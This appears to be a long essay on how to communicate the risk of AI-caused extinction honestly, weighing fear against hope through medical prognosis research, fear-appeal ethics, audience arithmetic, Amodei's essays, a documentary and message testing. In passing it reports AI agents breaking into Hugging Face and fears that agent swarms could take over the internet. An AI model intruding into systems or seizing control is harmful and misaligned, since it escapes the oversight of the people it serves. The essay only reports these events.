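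Philip Pettit thinks the hopeful hiker sets her estimate aside and acts as if she had a good chance, while Adrienne Martin thinks she keeps it in mind and treats it as good enough to act on. If Pettit is right, a public speaker needs listeners to stop thinking about the odds for a while, which is uncomfortably close to hiding them. If Martin is right, he can state the odds and argue that they are good enough to act on.

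The hiker can also tell herself things that she can't so easily tell others. Picturing the holiday deceives nobody. But if she promises an injured companion that they will both be on the beach in June, he may take it as a forecast and decide not to write a last letter to his children. A campaigner who shouts "we will win" has a similar problem, because the crowd at a rally probably hears determination but a newspaper reader may take the same words as a prediction.

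Some people keep working even when they think success is unlikely. In 2014 Soares reportedly gave only a 5 per cent chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI, and he was still campaigning in 2025. One LessWrong user questioned about thirty people who worked on existential risk. Some said that feeling bad wouldn't improve the odds, others that the work was right whatever the odds, and a few that it was exciting. But this group excluded anyone who had already given up. Its members also work on the problem full time, and may find it easier to believe that their efforts count than someone who has been asked to make a phone call.

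### Speaking plainly about bad odds

MIRI (2024) reported in its newsletter that it had since become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority. In the strategy update explaining the change, MIRI called honest communication a good default, partly because it brings ideas into the range that people are willing to discuss.

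Soares goes further in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, arguing that softened messages don't work. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that politicians had never understood it to be about extinction, since people who expect everyone to die don't usually respond by asking for annual reports. He thinks listeners notice this mismatch and become suspicious.

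As Soares acknowledges, the veto fits both explanations. But his point about the mismatch applies to hopeful endings too. If a speaker spends forty minutes on the end of the world and then recommends a yearly report, the audience may decide that he doesn't really believe in the danger, or doesn't believe in the remedy.

Soares's best evidence that people accept blunt warnings is the response to his book with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one was too busy. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements suggest that respectable people can take a blunt message seriously, but they don't show that it changes policy. The drafter of SB 1047 was impressed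 by them but still unsure that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

Soares thinks speakers should treat the danger as obviously serious, though he is referring to what they say, not recommending an arrogant tone. In the forum discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter thought courageous statements work because they leave the listener free to disagree. Another thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. Treating a belief as obvious can also mislead listeners, because a speaker who is 60 per cent sure but sounds certain gives a false impression of the odds, even if every sentence is true.

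Some readers want bad news to come with something to do. On the Effective Altruism Forum, tcelferact complained that posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die" were extremely tough emotionally and made the forum harder to use. tcelferact asked writers to have a good answer to the question of what they wanted readers to do, and considered Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* a success because, though harrowing, it called for particular policies.

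One reply put knowing the truth ahead of the emotional climate, and another agreed that truth should win where the two conflict. tcelferact had not asked anyone to censor a realistic assessment, and rejected a suggestion to let users hide pessimistic posts because those users might miss important information. So the two sides were fairly close, and would mainly disagree about an author who has bad news and no good answer. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he imagines people asking what he wants from them and replies that he has no realistic plan. That reply seems to fail the test, but inventing a plan to pass it would be worse.

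Climate campaigners have had a similar dispute. Overland, an Australian magazine, quotes the climate justice writer Mary Annaïse Heglar, who thinks the pressure to be hopeful and avoid alarm makes honest conversation impossible. Listeners can reasonably ask a pessimist to look for something useful they could do. If he can't find anything, he should be able to say so and ask for ideas.

### What doctors tell patients

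Doctors often have to combine hope with bad news. In 2003 the physicians Anthony Back, Robert Arnold and Timothy Quill advised colleagues to "hope for the best, and prepare for the worst" in a single conversation with a patient. A doctor might say she hopes the treatment works, then ask what the patient's family would need if it didn't.

Many doctors find this difficult. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* cites a study in which physicians said they would give a frank estimate only 37 per cent of the time, even to cancer patients who asked how long they had to live. Physicians interviewed for *Perils and payoffs for patients in serious illness conversations* worried that such talk could destroy a patient's hope and will to live, but they also knew that false hope could do harm.

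Hearing a pessimistic forecast seems to damage hope less than people fear. The research review *Communicating Effectively in Pediatric Cancer Care* reports that almost all parents of children with cancer want to know the prognosis, and most want as much detail as possible. In 2007 Jennifer Mack and colleagues found that parents who had heard more about the prognosis were more likely to say that the doctor's communication made them hopeful, even when a cure was unlikely. This doesn't prove that the information caused the hope, because a kind doctor may both explain more and be more encouraging.

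Recorded conversations at least show that people often talk about hope when the prognosis is poor. Mali, Humphrey and colleagues (2026), in *Language of Hope in Conversations between Pediatric Oncologists, Children with Advanced Cancer*, studied 132 conversations about children with brain tumours who were unlikely to survive. People talked about hope in 73 of them, and the oncologist raised it in about two thirds of those.

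Too much optimism can also hurt people later. In *Perspectives of Patients With Relapsed and Refractory Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, a few patients described hearing optimistic news early and being distressed when a cure became less likely. One said, "Raised my hopes and then my hopes got dashed." But most patients were not ready or willing to discuss the future with their doctors. A lecturer can't ask each listener how much they want to know, as a doctor can with a patient, and so has to choose one level of frankness for everyone in the room.

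Extinction is different in a more important way, because a patient can hope for things other than a cure. *Hope is strong* mentions better relationships with family and friends, less suffering and a peaceful death. In the British study *‘It’s given us the opportunity’*, a man whose consultant had given him 12 to 18 months was glad of the chance to plan how to spend them. But someone who expects extinction can have hopes like these too. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* quotes a letter from a mother to her infant daughter, in which she can't promise a good world but hopes to offer a good childhood.

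That hope is honest, and probably comforting, but it gives nobody a reason to go to the senator's meeting. If parents and patients feel hopeful after bad news because they have found something else to hope for, we can learn little from the medical evidence about whether people will still be willing to campaign when the odds are bad. The evidence still counts against the idea that an honest estimate destroys all hope.

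Doctors can also base a prognosis on thousands of earlier patients, while nobody has records of other civilisations that built superintelligent AI. An honest speaker therefore has to present his 5 per cent as a judgement that other informed people dispute.

### McQueen on judging fear appeals

*Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* also describes a study of video recordings in which doctors most often brought up death when a patient resisted the treatment they recommended. The doctors may have been right about both the treatment and the risk, but they were bringing up death to get their way. Anyone who warns the public about extinction to win support for a treaty is doing something similar.

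Most research on fear appeals is about whether they work. McQueen, following Aristotle, also considers their ethics, including several ways in which frightening people might be wrong. One is fear-mongering, which makes people more afraid than the evidence justifies. Between 1990 and 1998, the number of murder stories on American network news rose by an estimated 600 per cent while violent crime was falling. McQueen thinks most warnings about climate change are different, because people tend to underestimate that risk and an accurate warning corrects the mistake. This defence is harder to apply to AI because informed people disagree so much about the size of the risk.

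Fear can also close off debate. During the Red Scare, Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies gave Americans a choice between destruction and whatever the security state demanded. McQueen replies that a speaker can describe one threat and several possible responses. A politician who warns about a hostile neighbour could propose negotiations, sanctions, new alliances or military action, and let people argue about which to choose. A speaker who believes that only a treaty would prevent extinction can't honestly recommend laws that he thinks are useless, but he can explain what others propose and why he disagrees, so that the audience can judge.

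An accurate fear appeal can't be manipulative if manipulation requires deceit, but it might be if manipulation only requires bypassing someone's reasoning. Even if Caldicott's air-gun pellets represented the numbers accurately, their noise affected her audience in a way the figures alone would not have. McQueen points out that even a manipulative appeal isn't automatically wrong.

McQueen doesn't want speakers to drop hope, because fear isn't useful without it. Aristotle thought fear makes people deliberate, but that "no one deliberates about hopeless things". A speaker who wants citizens to think about what to do therefore has to give them some reason to believe they can escape. McQueen distinguishes people who are wrongly resigned, because they have a chance they don't see, from people who are rightly resigned, because they have none. Offering hope would correct the first group's error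 but deceive the second group. Even in 2022, Yudkowsky thought he might be wrong in some way that made survival possible, so he could have offered a little hope without lying.

McQueen would also ask people for courage, whereas much of the research recommends easy actions. Churchill asked for courage in 1940, when he urged the British to behave so that people in a thousand years would call it their finest hour. That appeal doesn't depend on good odds, and it resembles Yudkowsky's appeal to dignity. But it loses some of its force when the danger is extinction, because if we fail, nobody will be left to remember how we behaved.

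She leaves open how much misrepresentation would be acceptable if it moved people more than the truth did. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that climate communicators might have to exaggerate. The case for exaggerating seems weak for extinction risk, because the public can't easily check the estimates and must trust the people who make them. If one exaggeration were exposed, listeners would have a good reason to ignore the next warning.

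### A publicity rule

A speaker can't say everything to everyone, and few people mind if he talks about chips to engineers and about children to parents. One possible rule is that he may vary his emphasis if each audience could hear what he told the other without feeling deceived.

The rule handles simple cases well. If the speaker told donors that we have a 40 per cent chance of survival and told senators that we have a 5 per cent chance, either group would be right to feel deceived. The rule also excludes some true statements. Suppose he tells a hopeful audience only that a treaty would make us twelve times as likely to survive, and tells a worried one that we will probably all die. The two statements are consistent, but the first audience would feel misled on hearing the second. If Coxon is right that many AI executives sound calmer in public than in private, they break the rule too.

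Yudkowsky's April Fool's answer comforted readers who wanted to believe that the post was a joke, and let the others take it seriously. He hid nothing, since both groups could see the whole text, but some readers were confused about what he meant. Offering both readings isn't enough if people can't tell which one the speaker believes.

A speaker who tells everyone the same lie also satisfies the rule, because there is no second version to overhear. It therefore needs a second rule alongside it, that the speaker shouldn't say or imply anything he disbelieves. "Feeling deceived" is also too loose a standard, because some people feel deceived whenever a speaker leaves out their favourite point, and others never notice when they have been. It would be better to ask whether a listener would have a fair complaint, for example because the speaker left out something that would have changed her decision.

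With those changes, the pessimist can still give two different talks, one mostly about the treaty and the other mostly about the danger, as long as both audiences learn that he expects to fail and why he thinks the attempt is worthwhile. He needn't open with his estimate, and he should present it as his own judgement. But he can't leave it out of the hopeful talk, because the woman might want to know it before she gives up her evenings to the campaign. Nobody seems to have tested how many people would still pick up the phone after hearing that the treaty had one chance in ten.

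## Strategies for reaching both audiences

The two-audience argument also needs its fifth premise, that a speaker usually can't address fear-motivated and hope-motivated listeners separately. If she could, she would tell the first group about the danger and the second about the treaty, and it wouldn't matter whether the two messages undermine each other when combined.

Famous speakers can hardly address each audience separately. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down, and investors, engineers, rivals and governments all read the same essay. A newsletter article by Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers saw it as a marketing ploy and others as a proposal that was far too weak. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

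Speakers can find audiences by age, job, politics or favourite news programme, but they have no list of people moved by hope. A volunteer who talks to a parents' association and a union branch can more easily tailor each talk, because hardly anyone will hear both, but each group presumably includes people moved by fear and people moved by hope. So the premise that speakers must address both kinds of people at once holds up fairly well, mainly because speakers can't tell them apart.

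### How many listeners a mixed talk must move

Whether to mix danger and hope depends on who is probably in the audience. Suppose that fear motivates 60 of 100 listeners and hope motivates the other 40, and that a talk only about danger moves half of the first group and a tenth of the second. That talk moves 34 people (30 + 4), so a mixed talk has to move more than 34 to do better. If the split is 80 to 20, the danger-only talk moves 42 people (40 + 2), and a mixed talk has to move more than 42.

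The table adds a hope-only talk that works the same way in reverse, moving half of the hope-motivated and a tenth of the others.

| Fear-motivated listeners out of 100 | Danger-only talk moves | Hope-only talk moves | Mixed talk must move more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 42 | 42 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 34 | 26 | 34 |
| 80 | 42 | 18 | 42 |

A mixed talk that moves 40 per cent of each group is the best choice when the audience splits 60 to 40, but not when it splits 80 to 20. It also suits a speaker who doesn't know whether 80 or 20 of her 100 listeners are motivated by fear. If both are equally likely, a danger-only or hope-only talk moves 30 people on average, while the mixed talk moves 40.

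These figures include only gains. Suppose some of the hope-motivated listeners already volunteer for the campaign, and the danger-only talk demoralises ten of them so badly that they stop. Its net gain falls from 34 to 24. If the mixed talk drives away only two volunteers, it has to move more than 26 people to do better, instead of more than 34. If one volunteer is worth three people who sign a petition, the danger-only talk's net gain is only 4, and the mixed talk has to move more than 10.

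The correction matters most at meetings of existing campaigners. If a newcomer despairs after her first talk, the campaign loses only what she might have done later, because she wasn't yet doing anything for it.

### One conditional sentence

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, may be the shortest message in the AI debate to combine fear and hope. According to the title, building superhuman AI would kill everyone, but the "if" leaves a way out, since people could decide not to build it. A reader who thinks governments will forbid superhuman AI can agree with the title and still expect to live to old age.

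Strictly speaking, the title doesn't imply that we survive if nobody builds superhuman AI, because a war or a plague could kill us instead. But people tend to hear "if" as "only if". A child who hears "if you finish your peas, you can have ice cream" assumes that leaving the peas means no ice cream. Most readers probably interpret the title the same way, and any hope they get from it depends on that interpretation.

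A conditional title is practical because a journalist can't easily quote the danger without the condition. It also suits an honest pessimist, because it contains no estimate of whether anyone will build the technology.

The word "anyone" causes difficulties, though. If one company in one country is enough to kill everybody, a remedy has to cover the whole world, and Karl already doubts that governments would keep to a treaty. The woman in the lecture hall was never going to build superhuman AI, so "don't build it" gives her nothing to do. "Everyone dies" also leaves no room for doubt. A reader who thinks superhuman AI would have a 20 per cent chance of killing us has plenty of reason to want a treaty, but has to reject the title as false.

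CFG expects the line to fail with most people because a sentence this stark would catch their attention and then they would dismiss it. Its paper relies on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their worldview, often by playing down whatever reminded them. CFG acknowledges that it inferred this reaction from research on other subjects, with no direct experiment on AI.

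The evidence doesn't settle the matter. People at Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimates of the danger, but they had chosen to attend. Ettinger's frightening climate video also gave a conditional warning, but it didn't make viewers more willing to act. Nobody seems to have compared the book's title with a milder version, such as "If the race continues, we could all die".

CFG also cautions campaigners against judging the title by how their friends react. People who now work on AI safety were moved by early warnings of mortal danger, so they expect everyone else to respond the same way. But they may be unusual in being able to hear such warnings and carry on.

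### Separate essays by one author

Amodei has written about the benefits and the dangers of AI in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what might happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. It covers physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and the search for meaning when machines do most of the work.

He began by explaining why he had talked mostly about risk until then. He thought a company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist. He also disliked AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made the subject seem unreal. Finally, he thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do.

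That last reason is also an argument against writing the essay. If the cures are coming regardless, a reader who learns about them can become complacent and wait. Amodei wrote it because he thought that fear is "not enough" and that people need something to fight for. The essay could give them that without changing anyone's estimate of *p*, the chance of catastrophe if people do nothing, or *q*, the chance if enough of them act. A catastrophe would destroy more if the future is better, so each percentage point of risk that people remove is worth more.

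Amodei's companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), mixed fear with hope. He set out the dangers, including AI systems with hostile goals, terrorists with biological weapons, dictators and mass unemployment. He wanted to "jolt people awake", but he also wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and ended by saying that humanity has the strength to pass the test.

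Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of talking about AI. He thought that sensational voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and caused a backlash. He also called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. That could be true if people who hold it stop trying to prevent doom, but Yudkowsky came close to holding it and kept campaigning.

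Amodei was himself fatalistic about stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially. He called this "fundamentally untenable" because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on. He preferred to deny those countries chips, which would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully. A reader whose hopes depended on a global treaty would have found this more discouraging than the essay's passages on terrorists.

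By September Amodei had partly changed his mind. The essay on pacing starts with the diseases AI might cure and mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. It then describes the dangers and proposes a three-step plan: place outside evaluators inside every leading company, have companies in democracies coordinate with each other, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet.

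He also explained what a slowdown would achieve. He argued that nobody could have used extra time well in 2023, because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. With today's models, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The January essay didn't give readers this reason to think the remedy would work.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, though he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His objection is a good one even for people who are much more pessimistic, because a speaker who gives one number for the chance of doom hides the difference between *p* and *q*, which is the listener's whole reason to act.

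Nobody seems to have measured how these essays affected readers' beliefs or actions, but the press coverage shows how little control Amodei had over the balance between hope and fear. Axios headlined its article on the January essay "Anthropic's warning to the world". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* described a warning against both doomerism and dismissiveness. The essay takes well over an hour to read, so many people probably know it only from articles like these.

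Amodei can't choose which essay a person reads, or when. Someone who read only the January essay would know that he called a substantial slowdown untenable, but not that he called for companies to slow down in September. People who follow him closely read everything, including the parts meant for others. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi thought that readers who knew the basics but hadn't considered the dangers much would find plenty of good in the January essay. But thezvi, who is more worried than Amodei, objected to the word "doomerism" as a slur and to the way Amodei placed himself in a sensible middle. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complained that the November essay opens with AI's great potential, as Amodei always feels obliged to do, and asserts without argument that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

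This roughly matches the third premise's prediction that a worried reader will find the hopeful part unconvincing. But this is only one reader, whose complaint is about a missing argument. A hopeful opening with better reasons might have annoyed thezvi less.

Writing separate essays doesn't distance Amodei from his company either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A reader who distrusts Amodei for these reasons will distrust what he says about both cures and risks.

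### Opposed voices in one film

A film-maker can have different people voice the fear and the hope. In the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts whether this is a bad time to have a child. He starts with the pessimists. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, mentions friends working on AI risk who think their children "won't see high school". Roher's wife, Caroline Lindy, worries that he has become too depressed, so he turns to the optimists. They, including the AI start-up founder Guillaume Verdon, promise a world without poverty, disease or global warming.

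Roher then talks to people who run AI companies, including Altman and Amodei, and ends up as an "apocaloptimist". Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* defines this as someone who knows AI could be dangerous but thinks people can still shape where it goes.

The method lets each side speak with full conviction, which is hard for a lecturer who has to switch from terror to hope partway through a talk. Viewers also watch Roher become frightened, then relieved, then something in between, and they may go through the same stages.

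Reviewers disagreed about whether the film's approach worked. Nonfics' *The AI Doc* compared the film to a pendulum and praised its last act for going further than many documentaries, which stop at doom or after swinging to the other extreme. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, thought its greatest strength was trying to start a conversation instead of drawing conclusions. Screen Daily's *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* found it toothless and inconclusive for much the same reason. Engadget's reviewer felt "a bit of whiplash" in moving between people who expect utopia and people who expect extinction.

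The hopeful part attracted the most specific criticism. Screen Daily's reviewer called Verdon's contribution a facile sales pitch and didn't believe Roher when he seemed reassured by it. Tallerico wanted Roher to ask who would get the digital tutors and doctors, since the rich usually get such things first. Both reviewers wanted Roher to question the optimists harder, though neither objected to hope itself. A more sceptical interview might have made the good future easier to believe.

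Four reviews are a poor guide to how the film affected its audience. Screen Daily expected it to appeal mostly to people who weren't already following the controversy, which excludes critics who have heard all the arguments. A survey of cinema-goers before and after they saw the film would have been much more useful.

The format also has a weakness that better interviews wouldn't fix. Harris's friends and Verdon disagree about what will happen, and a viewer who can't judge between them may conclude that the truth lies halfway, even though equal time on screen doesn't make the two sides equally likely to be right. She may also just remember the speaker she already agreed with.

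A viewer who has heard both the hopes and the fears still needs something to do. The Nonfics reviewer took the film's message to be "do your part" and left cynical, doubting that most people would. According to the same review, Amodei says in the film that nobody knows where things are going, so people should carry on with whatever they were going to do anyway. But in his January essay, he wrote that we have no time to lose.

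### Different messages, or nearer dangers

Campaigns can avoid the choice between fear and hope about extinction by talking to people about concerns closer to their daily lives. The main evidence is a message test in CFG's paper, based on a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

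They used maximum difference scaling. In each question, a respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. After 15 questions, she had seen each message about three times on average. This method prevents people from giving every message the top rating, and it produces a ranking with some indication of how much more compelling one message is than another.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which did well whatever the wording. Messages about existential risk came last. In the detailed results, they ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, although the paper's summary says they came last in every group.

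A low rank doesn't show that a message fails. Someone who would sign a petition after any of the 18 messages and someone who would sign after none could give identical answers, because both had to choose. The test had no control group, and nobody in it signed anything. Three messages per theme is also very few. One sentence about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health, and the three sentences about extinction may also have represented their theme poorly.

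In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain, so a message about jobs may frighten people into doing that without helping a campaign for regulation. Children may be the better subject, since participants kept returning to real cases such as Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

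Speakers who move to nearer harms still rely on fear rather than hope, but the harms are ones people can picture. Messages about both jobs and children were stronger when the wording stressed the risk.

The paper also identifies two groups that should be easy to mobilise. They are two of twenty segments from a separate June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, which grouped respondents by their answers to fifteen questions. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly, trust it more than most people do, and are acutely worried that it will take their jobs. "World Guardians" are older and better off, and worry more about future generations than about their own work. Both groups vote and take part in civic action more than average.

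A campaign could reach these segments separately, because the first prefers international news and the second prefers national and local television. But the segments don't divide people by whether fear or hope motivates them, and the Urbanites seem to be motivated by both. The American message test was a different survey, so it doesn't show how either segment would respond to the messages.

CFG, a think tank, wrote the paper with the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and Blue State, a campaign agency. They wanted to find a message that would mobilise people, and organisations that run campaigns have some interest in showing that the right campaign would work. But the researchers say that warnings of extinction did move them, so the result went against their own experience.

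Their plan depends on public anger about chatbots and suicide, which could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections that would also help against a catastrophe. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single cause, the environment. But they admit that the campaign could stall at parental controls and content warnings, which would satisfy the public and do nothing about extinction. It is also hard to see how a campaign about teenagers and chatbots would lead to a treaty on chips.

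The result may also be out of date. According to the paper, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded because its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. In October 2025, there had been no comparable AI event. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In dial tests that Engagious ran in August 2026, participants found catastrophic risks plausible after hearing about the break-in.

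Telling different groups different things carries a further risk, because they may compare notes. In the room of 60 and 40, suppose the speaker could give each group the talk that suits it. She would persuade half of each, 50 people in all, compared with 40 for the mixed talk. Now suppose the private messages might leak, and that half of the people she persuaded would then feel tricked and drop out. Separate talks would leave more people persuaded on average only if the chance of a leak were below 40 per cent, or below 20 per cent if everyone she persuaded would drop out.

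That calculation leaves out the fact that fewer people will believe her next talk. A leak does much less harm if she has followed the publicity rule and told neither group anything the other could fairly complain about. The rule is awkward for a campaigner who talks only about jobs but privately expects extinction. A parent who joins to protect children from chatbots may reasonably want to know that the organisers' real aim is to stop superhuman AI.

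### Asking before choosing where to begin

Someone who talks to people one at a time can find out what they think before trying to change their minds. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, sorts the obstacles into four kinds: the risk is hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on. This list is of little use to campaigners who don't know which obstacle a listener has met, though PauseAI doesn't tell them to ask.

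A listener who laughs may be afraid of looking foolish, and more facts won't help with that. Someone who thinks a stop button would easily fix the problem needs to hear why it wouldn't. For a listener who doesn't feel that the end of the world is a big deal, PauseAI suggests making it personal, because humanity includes his friends and family. Someone who believes all of it and feels powerless needs something to do, such as writing a letter, going to a protest or joining a group. The woman in the lecture hall is in this last group, so another forty minutes about the danger wouldn't help her.

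A speaker would learn most of what he needs to know by asking a listener for her own estimates of *p* and *q*. If he also asked how she feels when she thinks about the danger, he might be able to tell whether she is calm because she disagrees or is avoiding the subject.

In the invented room of 100 listeners, the right message has a 50 per cent chance of moving a person and the wrong one has a 10 per cent chance. If the speaker guesses each person's motive at random, she moves 30 people, fewer than if she had told everyone about the danger. To beat the mixed talk, which moves 40, she has to be right about more than 75 of them, which seems very unlikely unless she asks them.

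Even when asked, people may not know what moves them. No one seems to have run a trial of this approach for extinction risk, so its advantage over an ordinary talk is a guess.

The questions are also useless if the speaker has already decided what the answers mean. PauseAI urges patience with people in denial, which is kind, but it also treats the belief that AI warnings are hype as mainly a comfort against a frightening truth. Some people believe this because they have noticed that the companies issuing the warnings are selling shares. PauseAI replies that the companies were almost silent about the risks until May 2023. That was a fair point at the time, but it won't convince anyone who has read the essays Amodei has published since.

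Asking a hundred people individually, at fifteen minutes each, would take 25 hours, compared with fifty minutes for the lecture. A speaker with a full hall can instead ask for two shows of hands, first on whether the danger is real and then on whether anything could be done about it. If nearly everyone raises a hand the first time and hardly anyone the second, he can cut the forty minutes on danger to ten and spend the rest of the lecture on the treaty.
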